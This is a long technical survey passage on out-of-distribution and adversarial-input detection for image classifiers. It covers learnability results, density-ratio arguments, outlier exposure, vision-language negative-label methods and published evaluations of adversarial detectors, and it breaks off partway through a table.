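Test images of unseen classes usually come from a different collection than images of the known classes, so a filter may detect a difference in photographic style rather than an unseen class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by searching ImageNet's validation set for mislabelled images. It identifies 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small striped fish) labelled "electric ray". Annotators used image searches and a language model's descriptions to help identify each object, and kept only images on which they agreed.

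They tested eight networks with 21 scores each. The lowest miss rate, 64.4%, came from a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance applied to DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters. The best score for a ResNet-50 had a miss rate of 80.2%. Mahalanobis-type distances had the lowest miss rate on six of the eight networks, although the plain Mahalanobis distance had been the weakest score in the OpenOOD table for ImageNet.

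For EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight, the lowest miss rate was 1.2% on photographs of plants, 16.9% on NINCO (a hand-checked set of near images) and 65.0% on the new images. Each figure is for whichever of the 21 scores did best on that dataset, so someone who had to choose a score in advance would probably miss more.

The new images are unusually difficult because they had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they do not show how often a filter would fail on an average unseen class. Some of the older results, however, are too favourable. EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that supplied the images for another test set, ImageNet-OOD. Its 18.8% miss rate on that test set therefore partly reflects classes it had already seen.

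### The objection that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas cannot fix filters that read the trained classifier. Logit scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, and feature scores measure how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

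Logit scores separated images of unseen classes from the ambiguous ImageNet photographs mentioned earlier, which show objects from several classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A hospital might accept a filter that rejects ambiguous scans, since the classifier often gets them wrong. Letting through confident answers about conditions absent from its training data is a more serious failure.

Filters that read a trained classifier's outputs often miss out-of-distribution images. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on three collections of such images, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images. On average, filters based on confidence wrongly accepted 66.5% of the out-of-distribution images. The average was also above 60% for filters based on the largest logit, the energy or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. In a smaller experiment, a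 network trained only on cars and trucks gave dogs the same range of confidence as trucks.

The evidence from text is less clear. For the language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the paper's detailed results show miss rates of 83% to 88% on QNLI, while its main text gives a figure above 92%. The miss rate was 95% to 96% on SNLI, a set of sentences based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model can label its examples correctly, and accepting them is not necessarily a mistake.

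Feature scores fail when known and unseen classes have similar features. In the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, dogs had similar features to cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. If the features overlapped completely, no other formula applied to them could do much better.

In other cases, the features contain a usable distinction, but a distance computed over all of them does not reveal it. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1. Ordinary inputs then have a squared distance from their class average of about 1,000, give or take 45. A fox that differs from the average dog by 5 units in a single feature adds only 25 to this, which is less than the ordinary variation. If the filter used only ten features, including that one, the squared distance would be about 10, give or take 4.5, for ordinary inputs and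 about 35 for the fox.

Li and colleagues found this effect in four ImageNet networks. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.1 on average. But they needed outside images to choose the directions, and the best directions for one outside collection made detection worse on others. An engineer who has only ordinary data therefore cannot tell which directions to keep.

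Li and colleagues trained the linear classifier described earlier on both ordinary and outside images, intending it to show the best that any feature score could achieve. They overstate their case when they call its remaining error irreducible, because a linear classifier can miss curved boundaries that another method might find in the same features. The filters did worse than this classifier even when the features contained a usable difference, which is better evidence for their argument.

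Combining scores did not reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and the confidence on the same scale and added them. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat its simpler components either. A combination helps when one score catches inputs that the other misses, but logits are computed from features, so if the features do not distinguish a fox from a dog, the logits do not either.

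### Uncertainty about the parameters

Ensembles and Bayesian methods offer a possible answer to the problem of ambiguous inputs, because they can separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

The average entropy is called aleatoric uncertainty and reflects ambiguity in the input. The disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty and reflects how poorly the data determine the weights. Suppose two networks both give a blurred animal a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog. The average prediction is uncertain, but the disagreement is zero. If one network gives a fox a 100% chance of being a cat and the other gives it a 100% chance of being a dog, the average prediction is the same, but all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. A filter that measures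 disagreement would accept the blurred animal and reject the fox.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, whether or not unseen classes exist. In standard statistical models, the uncertainty in a parameter is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. In the earlier Bayesian example, the gap between two logits and its standard deviation both grew by 0.5 per unit of distance, and the averaged confidence far from the data was 0.84. With 100 times as many examples of cats and dogs, the standard deviation would grow by only 0.05 per unit. Nearly every plausible network would then choose the same class, so the averaged confidence would be close to 1 and the filter would be less likely to reject a horse.

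They showed this with a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an ImageNet network. As the training set grew, the layer got worse at detecting out-of-distribution images, and its performance approached that of a layer with fixed weights.

The objection holds more easily for a single linear layer, because data in one region determine its behaviour everywhere. Deep networks are more flexible, so several of them can agree on every cat and dog and still disagree about foxes. More training images of cats and dogs may or may not remove that disagreement, so an engineer who uses an ensemble as a filter would have to retest it on out-of-distribution inputs whenever the training set grows.

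### Replies and the effect of scale

Some apparent failures come from badly built tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a filter that had an AUROC of 0.326 at detecting memos among other office documents. Both the network's training data and the data that defined "ordinary" for the filter contained memos, so the filter correctly treated them as familiar. Removing memos from both sets and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911.

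Balachandran nevertheless supports the main finding of Li and colleagues. In 19 correctly built tests on images, documents and text, a classifier trained on labelled outside examples separated outside from ordinary examples with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no filter fitted only to ordinary data matched it. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs found signs of the memo problem in only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outside set, which Balachandran attributes to how similar the two datasets are. Faulty tests are therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern.

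Scale has made a bigger difference. The largest network Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2, still missed 45% to 56% of ImageNet-OOD with logit scores, compared with 77% to 82% for a ResNet-50. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) continued the comparison with the newer DINOv3. They left the pretrained network unchanged and measured each input's Mahalanobis distance to a single average of all ordinary inputs, without class labels.

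With 200 ImageNet classes as ordinary data, the AUROC on NINCO rose from 0.700 for the small version of DINOv3 to 0.908 for the large one. On SSB-hard, a larger set of near images, it rose from 0.714 to 0.865. For a classifier trained on the 200 classes, *Mining the Shadows* (2026) lists AUROCs of 0.655 on NINCO and 0.584 on SSB-hard with Mahalanobis distance, and 0.863 and 0.804 with the classifier's confidence. On both sets, the large DINOv3 therefore beat the classifier's own confidence, but the small one did not.

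The choice of score also mattered less with the large network. Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a more elaborate score based on a small diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise, in this case from the features. The two scores' average AUROCs on the two near sets differed by 0.093 with the small network and by 0.005 with the large one.

Text results mostly followed the same pattern. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for detecting requests that an assistant doesn't support rose from 0.856 to 0.903 as the Qwen3 language model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For distinguishing film reviews from other kinds of text, it rose only from 0.939 to 0.951, and the much older BERT reached 0.965.

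These gains are consistent with the objection from Li and colleagues, which concerns classifiers trained only on the known classes. They recommend broad pretraining as an aid. DINOv3's training set of about 1.7 billion images probably includes many of the objects in the test sets, so an object that is also new to the pretrained network would be a harder test.

Even with good features, a filter needs information about which differences matter. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this with vision-language models, which measure how well a picture matches a written label. Given only the names of the 1,000 known classes, SigLIP2-g, a model with 1.9 billion parameters, missed 71.8% of the mislabelled ImageNet images. Adding about 19,600 names of similar outside classes, generated by a language model, reduced the miss rate to 51.3%. With the correct names of the 522 outside classes, the rate was 6.0%.

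## Filters given information about what lies outside

The filters described so far use only the trained classifier and ordinary inputs, so they have no examples of what they should reject. Mathematical results show that ordinary inputs give little information about what to reject. Many newer filters therefore use outside information, such as photographs of other objects or the names of other classes.

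### What a filter can learn from ordinary inputs alone

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when a method can learn to detect outside inputs from ordinary examples alone. They consider a collection of possible situations, each pairing an ordinary distribution with an outside one. Detection is learnable for that collection if a single method, given enough ordinary examples, comes as close as desired to the best available filter's performance in every situation. The method has no information about which outside distribution it faces or how common outside inputs are.

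Leaving aside the classifier's own mistakes, if a share u of the inputs comes from outside, then

error = (1 − u) × false-alarm rate + u × miss rate.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if, for every u,

lowest error = (1 − u) × lowest false-alarm rate + u × lowest miss rate.

The right-hand side is normally zero, because accepting everything produces no false alarms and rejecting everything produces no misses. The condition therefore requires a single filter that makes almost no errors of either kind.

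When ordinary and outside inputs overlap, no method trained only on ordinary examples can find the best filter in every situation. Suppose a fifth of the ordinary inputs and a fifth of the outside inputs are blurred animals that look exactly alike. If 10% of the traffic comes from outside, accepting the blurred animals gives an error of 2% and rejecting them gives 18%. If 90% comes from outside, the two error rates swap. The ordinary training examples are the same in both cases, so the method must produce the same filter for both. Accepting or rejecting all the blurred animals puts the error 16 percentage points above the best possible in one case, and accepting half puts it 8 points above in both. More ordinary examples would not help. Because some situations involve overlap, detection is not learnable over the collection of all situations.

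Ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable either. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of filters with limited capacity, such as those a neural network of fixed size can represent. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that detection was still not learnable when they removed the capacity limit and relaxed the definition to "non-uniform" learnability. This definition lets the number of examples depend on the situation, with no maximum fixed in advance.

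To see why in a simplified case, suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly over all the numbers between 0 and 1 except one, and every outside input equals the missing number. No finite sample reveals which number is missing. A filter that accepts 90% of the range accepts 90% of ordinary inputs, but if the missing number was picked at random, the filter also has a 90% chance of accepting it, which is no better than guessing. Garov and Chaudhuri show that when half the inputs come from outside, no method can keep its expected error below 25% in every situation where ordinary and outside inputs don't overlap. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a sufficiently simple set of filters contains a perfect one.

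Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions:

- **A known gap.** If outside inputs always lie more than some known distance from ordinary ones, a filter can accept everything within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an outside input, and its false-alarm rate falls as examples accumulate. If the ordinary data also fit in a region of known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough.
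- **Smooth densities.** If the two distributions do not overlap and the density of either one cannot change faster than a known rate, detection is learnable without a gap.
- **Finitely many possible inputs.** Fang and colleagues prove that a large enough network can then learn to detect outside inputs that do not overlap with ordinary ones. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-10 images has more than 7,000 digits, so no training set comes close to covering them.

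The impossibility results concern methods that must work against every outside distribution in a collection. A particular filter can still be good at detecting one kind of outside input, such as foxes, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that common test sets may happen to satisfy favourable assumptions. But assuming a gap between ordinary and outside inputs, or a smooth density, already requires information about the outside, and ordinary examples cannot confirm it. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether detection is feasible when unseen classes resemble the known ones.

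### Density and density ratio

A filter needs information about outside inputs as well as a description of the ordinary data, even if that description is perfect. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outside inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation.

| Input | Ordinary density | Outside density | Density ratio |
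|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 |

The inputs −2 and 2 are equally unusual among ordinary inputs, so a filter that uses only the ordinary density must treat them alike. But under the outside distribution, 2 is about 7.4 times as likely as it is under the ordinary one, and −2 is about 400 times less likely.

When both filters are set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, a density filter rejects everything below -1.96 or above 1.96 and misses 48% of outside inputs, while a filter based on the density ratio rejects everything above 1.64 and misses 36%. The AUROC is 0.855 for the density filter and 0.921 for the density-ratio filter.

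A worse model of the ordinary data can make a better filter. If an engineer wrongly assumes that ordinary inputs have a mean of −10, the modelled density falls steadily as the input rises from −2 to 2, which ranks these inputs in the same order as the density ratio. This works only because the outside inputs lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the same mistake would make the filter worse than guessing.

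Density also depends on how the data are recorded. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If a camera stores the square of the brightness instead, the density at the first value becomes nine times the density at the second. The ratio of the training data's density to the outside data's density at any given input stays the same, because the change multiplies both by the same factor.

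### Generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, and some types can estimate the density of a new image. A filter can reject images with low density, but this is unreliable because the models sometimes assign higher density to images from outside the training distribution than to images from within it.

Even a perfect model of ordinary images can give outside images a higher density. Suppose images have 100 independent features, each with mean 0, and with variance 1 in ordinary images and 0.25 in outside images. The squared distance from the centre is then about 100 for ordinary images and 25 for outside ones. Density is highest at the centre, so the model gives nearly every outside image a higher density than nearly every ordinary image. Smooth or low-contrast images might get higher densities in this way from a model trained on varied photographs.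 The density ratio would identify them, because their density under the outside distribution is higher still.

One proposed remedy is to reject atypical inputs, even if their density is high. In this example, a squared distance of 25 from the centre would be suspicious because ordinary images have about 100. But Li and colleagues point out that the result depends on which quantity the filter checks. An image exactly at the centre has an atypical distance but a typical average feature value, since ordinary images also average about zero.

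Their experiments confirm that a better model is not always a better filter. They trained normalising flows, a type of generative model that calculates densities exactly, on photographs of celebrities' faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. As the models fitted the faces better, detection improved at first but eventually got worse. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on textures. When the researchers added noise to texture images, the model often restored them accurately even though it had not trained on them, so its error was of little use for detecting them.

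Part of the difficulty is that a density reflects details irrelevant to the filter's purpose. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds would rate an ordinary dog as far more suspicious than a cat. A filter meant to catch other animals should ignore this difference, but it cannot learn to do so from the images alone.

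### Outlier exposure

Engineers can instead supply examples of outside images during training. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give such images equal probabilities for all K classes. It minimises

average of −log P(correct class) on ordinary images + α × average of −(1/K) Σ log P(class k) on outside images,

where α sets the weight of the outside images. The method resembles the training on noise described earlier, but uses real photographs. At test time, low confidence marks an image as suspicious.

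If r(x) is the density ratio between the outside and ordinary training images, the loss is lowest when

P(class k) = (true probability of k + α × r(x) / K) / (1 + α × r(x)).

With ten classes and α = 0.5, an image that certainly shows a dog if it is ordinary should ideally get a confidence above 0.99 when the density ratio r(x) is 0.01, and 0.25 when r(x) is 10. Outlier exposure therefore teaches the classifier about this ratio, but only for the outside images in its training set. The loss does not constrain the output where neither ordinary nor outside training images occur.

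In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with outlier exposure and with an extra class for outside images. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outside training images came from Tiny ImageNet-597, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs from 597 classes. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, they came from the other 800 classes. The outside test images came from different classes or collections. All figures are percentages.

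| Known classes | Training | Miss rate, near | Miss rate, far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 48.2 | 31.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 19.8 | 13.1 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Extra class | 22.6 | 14.4 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 54.8 | 58.7 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 30.7 | 54.8 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Extra class | 30.5 | 51.1 | 76.0 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Ordinary | 54.8 | 35.4 | 86.4 |
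| 200 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | 52.6 | 35.2 | 85.8 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Extra class | 51.6 | 34.3 | 86.3 |

For CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered the miss rate by 24 percentage points on near images but by only 4 on far ones, although far images are usually easier to detect. This is probably because the near test images include Tiny ImageNet, a separate set of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and so resemble the outside images used in training, while the far ones include digits, house numbers and textures.

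On ImageNet, 800 additional classes made almost no difference, and outlier exposure lowered the AUROC on far images from 0.901 to 0.882. In this test, the ordinary and outside training images came from the same collection, so the network could not separate them by photographic style. Some of the large gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from recognising style rather than unseen classes.

Wan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the uniform target, which trains a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks to treat a school bus as equally unlike all three. Their method replaces that target with a softened version of the classifier's prediction, so that the bus stays closer to "truck". This reduced the miss rate on far images for CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to about 46%, but the improvement on ImageNet was only about two percentage points.

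Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate under covariate shift. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of outside images, then tested it on corrupted images and on pictures of the same classes from other collections. Its accuracy was more than 10% lower than an ordinarily trained network's. A blurred dog may look more like the outside training images than the ordinary ones, and the network has learned to give every class similar probability for such images. Detection of most unseen classes improved, but detection of handwritten digits did not. A hospital that uses outlier exposure could therefore catch some unknown conditions but misread more images from new scanners.

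### A class for "none of these"

Adding an extra class trains the network to assign outside images to that class. With the same weight α, the ideal probability of the extra class is α × r(x) / (1 + α × r(x)), so it depends on the same density ratio as outlier exposure. The extra class avoids a problem with outlier exposure, where equal probabilities could mean either an outside image or an ambiguous ordinary one.

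It also has the same weakness. In the example with normal distributions, suppose the engineer trains the extra class on outside inputs with mean 2. The filter learns to reject inputs above 1.64 and misses 36% of similar outside inputs. If the outside inputs encountered in use have a mean of −2 instead, it misses more than 99.9% of them. The density filter, which uses no information about outside inputs, would miss 48% in either case.

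The keyboard-and-porcupine network of Li and colleagues failed in this way. They used a language model to measure how similar the class names were, and found that the extra class worked well only for test classes similar to those used to train it. Better coverage requires more varied examples, and the ImageNet results above suggest that even hundreds of extra classes may not be enough for difficult images.

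### Comparing an image with names of other classes

With a vision-language model, an engineer can describe outside classes in words instead of collecting pictures of them. CLIP, the best-known such model, learned from captioned images. It turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, which are similar if the text fits the image. A CLIP classifier compares an image with the name of each known class, and a filter can add the names of outside classes to the comparison.

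Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual score, which in simplified form is

score(x) = Σ e^(similarity to known name) / (Σ e^(similarity to known name) + Σ e^(similarity to outside name)).

The filter rejects images with a low score. Suppose a photograph of a fox contributes 3 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 16 for "fox". Its score is (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 16), or 0.2. If the list contains "wolf" instead of "fox", and "wolf" contributes 2, the score is (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. The filter may then accept the photograph.

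Engineers often take the outside names from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keep those least similar to the known names. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper, uses 10,000 names selected this way. Peng and colleagues warn that similarity between names is unreliable, so the list can include words that describe known classes. If "hound" is on the list, an ordinary photograph of a dog may match it almost as well as it matches "dog", which halves the score and can cause a false alarm.

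Their correction treats the word list as a mixture, in which a share τ of the words fits known classes and the rest does not. For each image,

average for true outside names = (average over list − τ × average for names of known classes) / (1 − τ),

where each average is of e^(similarity). If the list averages 0.5, names of known classes average 4 and τ is 0.1, the corrected average is about 0.11. Estimating τ would require labelled data, so Peng and colleagues choose it by hand.

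Language models can also propose the names. *NegAS* (2026), which applies the idea to object detection, asks a language model for candidates and discards those, such as "school bus" and "sofa", that are too similar to known classes. This prevents false alarms if a school bus counts as a bus. But for a dog classifier, the same rule might discard "wolf" and "fox", the names the filter needs most. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a filter with generated names missed far more images than one with the correct names.

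In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed a picture of each known class to a model that accepts images and text, and asked it to suggest outside classes. The pictures steered its suggestions towards similar classes, which is useful for near classes but not for distant ones. For those, the researchers had an image generator draw an outside object and showed the model that picture instead.

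The version for distant classes had an average miss rate of 1.43% on classifiers of birds, cars, food and pets, with plants, animals, scenes and textures as outside images. A simpler score that uses only the largest similarity to a known name averaged 1.59%, though it did better on birds and pets. For such easily distinguished images, CLIP's pretraining already supplies most of the useful information, and outside names add little.

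Medical images are harder to filter. *CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) uses two vision-language models trained on medical data. Its filter is given no names for what lies outside the known classes. It records how well an image matches each known description at several layers of the network, combines this with visual features, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from ordinary images. With one model, the filter's AUROC was 0.875 on tissue slides from related but different sources. With the other, it did worse than a Mahalanobis distance on the visual features alone. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that unseen conditions remain difficult to detect, and that methods that work well with one model or kind of shift often do poorly with another.

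### What "unseen" means for a model trained on the web

Vision-language models have probably seen many of the objects in common tests of unseen classes. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that "unseen class" is no longer a workable definition of an out-of-distribution input for these models. The training data cover an open-ended range of concepts, and most developers do not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check whether a class is absent.

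One proposal is to ask how well a model has learned a concept instead of whether it has seen it. The proposed test contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about objects that are incidental to a picture or have an unusual form. Several image-text models found these cases by scoring how well each picture matched an object's name, and people then checked the selection. Ten current vision-language models did notably worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Some of this drop is expected, because the selection favours pictures that similar models match poorly. The test also measures something different from the detection of unseen classes, since the models could have answered every question correctly.

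For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, "unseen" can still clearly mean "not on the list". A fox is outside a list of cats and dogs even if the filter's underlying model was trained on a million images of foxes. That training is a large part of what makes the filter useful. Among 54 ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the collection that the ImageNet-OOD images came from, were much better at detecting those images, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

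Such results do not show how the filter will handle a newly described disease or a product released last month. The pretrained model may have no useful features for either, and a list of outside names may not include them. Testing this would require objects that first appeared after developers collected the model's training data.

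## Filters for adversarial inputs

Foxes and textures do not change in response to a filter, but attackers do. An attacker who knows how a filter works can adjust an input until the classifier gets it wrong and the filter accepts it. Such an adaptive attack usually searches, within the budget, for the change δ that maximises

classifier's loss at x + δ − c × filter's suspicion of x + δ,

where c balances the two aims. The attack on the statistical filter in *USAD* (2026) has this form. Many earlier filters seemed effective only because their designers tested them with attacks that ignored the filter.

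### What the filters look for

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's probabilities for an image with its probabilities for a simplified copy:

suspicion(x) = Σ |P(class k) for x − P(class k) for simplified x|.

One filter compares a classifier's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy, which may be blurred or have fewer brightness levels. Suppose the simplification merges 256 levels into 8 bands of 32. If an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 104, it stays in the band from 96 to 127 and the change disappears. A pixel raised from 126 to 130 crosses into the next band, so some of the attack survives. The filter scores suspicion by adding up the changes in the class probabilities. If a cat-and-dog classifier gives an attacked image of a dog a 0.9 probability of being a cat, and the simplified copy only 0.2, the cat and dog probabilities each change by 0.7, so the score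 is 1.4. The method works if simplification undoes attacks but rarely changes the answer on ordinary images.

Reconstruction filters use a model trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images, and reject an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from it. Purification instead passes the rebuilt image to the classifier, in the hope that rebuilding has removed the attacker's changes. Both methods depend on the model reproducing ordinary content but not those changes.

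A third group of filters measures whether an input's features lie where those of ordinary inputs do. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, apply four such measures to vision-language models: nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance, density and local dimensionality. The last of these uses the distances r from an input to its nearest ordinary examples:

local dimensionality = −1 / (average of log(r / largest r)).

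If an input's three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is about 1.4. If they are at 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 7.1. The second estimate is higher because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface in a space with many dimensions, so neighbours there tend to be about equally far away. A high value therefore suggests that the input has left the thin region that ordinary inputs occupy. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that the features of vision-language models concentrate in a few directions, and that attacks push them into directions ordinary images rarely use.

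Other filters compare each query with earlier ones to detect black-box attacks, which often involve sending a system many nearly identical inputs. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an attack designed to evade such filters succeeded only by adding a lot of noise. But an attacker who develops an attack on a substitute network may need to send the real system only the finished image.

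Certified detectors assume only that an attack's size is limited. For a given ordinary input, they come with a proof that the system will either correctly label or reject each altered version within some distance of that input.

### The tests of 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers. They first tried a strong attack that ignored the detection method. If that failed, they tried an attack designed to evade it. The table summarises the results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. "Larger" means that the attacker's change had a larger average L2 norm than the change needed to fool an unprotected network.

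| Method | Attack that ignored the filter | Attack aimed at the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacks | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeded on digits, with changes 10% larger |
| Second network that reads the image | Caught 98% on digits | Always succeeded on digits, with changes 13% larger |
| Second network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded, with changes 34% larger |
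| Rare pixel patterns | Worked on digits, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| Classifier restricted to common pixel patterns | – | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Patterns in inner layers | Rejected 92% of ordinary digits and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
| Statistical test on a batch of images | Missed batches of 100 digits and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
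| Density of features | Worked on digits, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on digits, with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement under dropout | Caught 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time |
| Blurring before classification | Corrected 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeded, with no larger changes |

The results contradict several assumptions behind these methods. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the attacked images had a higher feature density than the originals, so the attack had moved them closer to the ordinary data. The filter for rare pixel patterns worked on digit images because their borders are almost always black and the attack had altered some border pixels. An attacker could evade this filter by leaving the borders alone, and CIFAR-10 images have no such borders.

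Blurring failed because it amounts to adding one fixed layer to the network, and the longer network is just as easy to attack. Feature squeezing is harder to evade because the original and the simplified copy must both get the same wrong label, but an attacker can search for an input that meets this condition. Carlini and Wagner also tested a simple form of reconstruction, which rebuilds each digit from its most common patterns before classifying it, and found that it made a convolutional network no more robust.

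Dropout was the most effective defence. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still could not see them. The first attack aimed at this defence failed, with 60% of the attacked images still detected. Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack's objective to fool many random versions of the network at once, and the new attack succeeded. A failed adaptive attack may therefore mean only that the attack was badly designed.

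Keeping the filter's details secret did not help much either. An attacker who trained a copy of the extra-class network on different data fooled the original 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed without the filter. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers attack their own filters with strong methods, test on datasets harder than digits, and report how many attacks a filter catches at a 1% false-alarm rate.

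### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

These attacks defeated particular filters but did not rule out a better one. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that any filter that detects attacks of a given size can be used to build a classifier that correctly classifies inputs attacked at half that size, if computing time does not matter.

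Let F be a classifier combined with a filter, so that F either labels an input or rejects it. F is robust at distance ε for an ordinary input x with correct label y if

- F accepts x and labels it y, and
- for every input within distance ε of x, F either gives the label y or rejects it.

The first condition excludes systems that reject everything. One can use F to build a classifier C that always gives a label. If F accepts an input, C uses F's label. If F rejects it, C searches for an input within distance ε/2 that F accepts and uses that input's label. If it finds none, C guesses.

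Suppose F is robust at distance ε for x, and an attacker changes x into z, at most ε/2 away. C labels z correctly, for these reasons:

1. If F accepts z, its label must be y, because z is within ε of x.
2. If F rejects z, the search will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and F accepts x.
3. The search may find some other input w instead. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to w, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
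4. F accepts w, and w is within ε of x, so F must label it y.

C is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where F is robust at ε. It is also at least as accurate as F on unaltered inputs, because it returns F's answer whenever F accepts the input.

The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 00000 and 1 as 11111. Noise that flips up to four digits cannot turn one codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect the error. If the noise flips at most two digits, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearer codeword, for example by reading 01001 as 00000. In Tramèr's proof, the ordinary image is the codeword, the attack is the noise, and C corrects the error by finding a nearby input that F accepts.

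The converse also holds. Given a classifier C that is robust at distance ε/2, one can build a filter that searches within ε/2 of each input and rejects it if C labels any point there differently. Suppose C gives the correct label y to x and to every point within ε/2 of x. The filter then accepts x. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to a point z that C mislabels, the midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both. C labels the midpoint y, so the search around z finds a different label and the filter rejects z.

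This filter is less accurate than C on unaltered inputs because it also rejects ordinary inputs close to where the label changes. The proof also requires a midpoint between two inputs, which can be found for images by averaging them but doesn't exist for two words that differ by a single letter.

### Checking published claims

C is far too slow to use because it would have to search all the images around each input. But it needs no training data beyond what F used, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, and the difficulty is doing as well on new ones. A filter that appears to detect far larger attacks than the theorem leads us to expect is therefore either a breakthrough in classification or, more probably, less effective than its test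 results indicate.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, the robust accuracy it implied was at least

1 − classifier's error rate − false-alarm rate − miss rate.

One detector from 2021 had error rates of 5%, 20% and 19% on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an L2 norm of up to 4. Those rates imply that a classifier could reach at least 56% accuracy under attacks with a norm of up to 2, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. On handwritten digits, the attack budget used for the same detector was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace a 3 with a real 8.

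Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond the best then known. The table shows four of them.

| Detector | Data | Largest change | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | L2 norm 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
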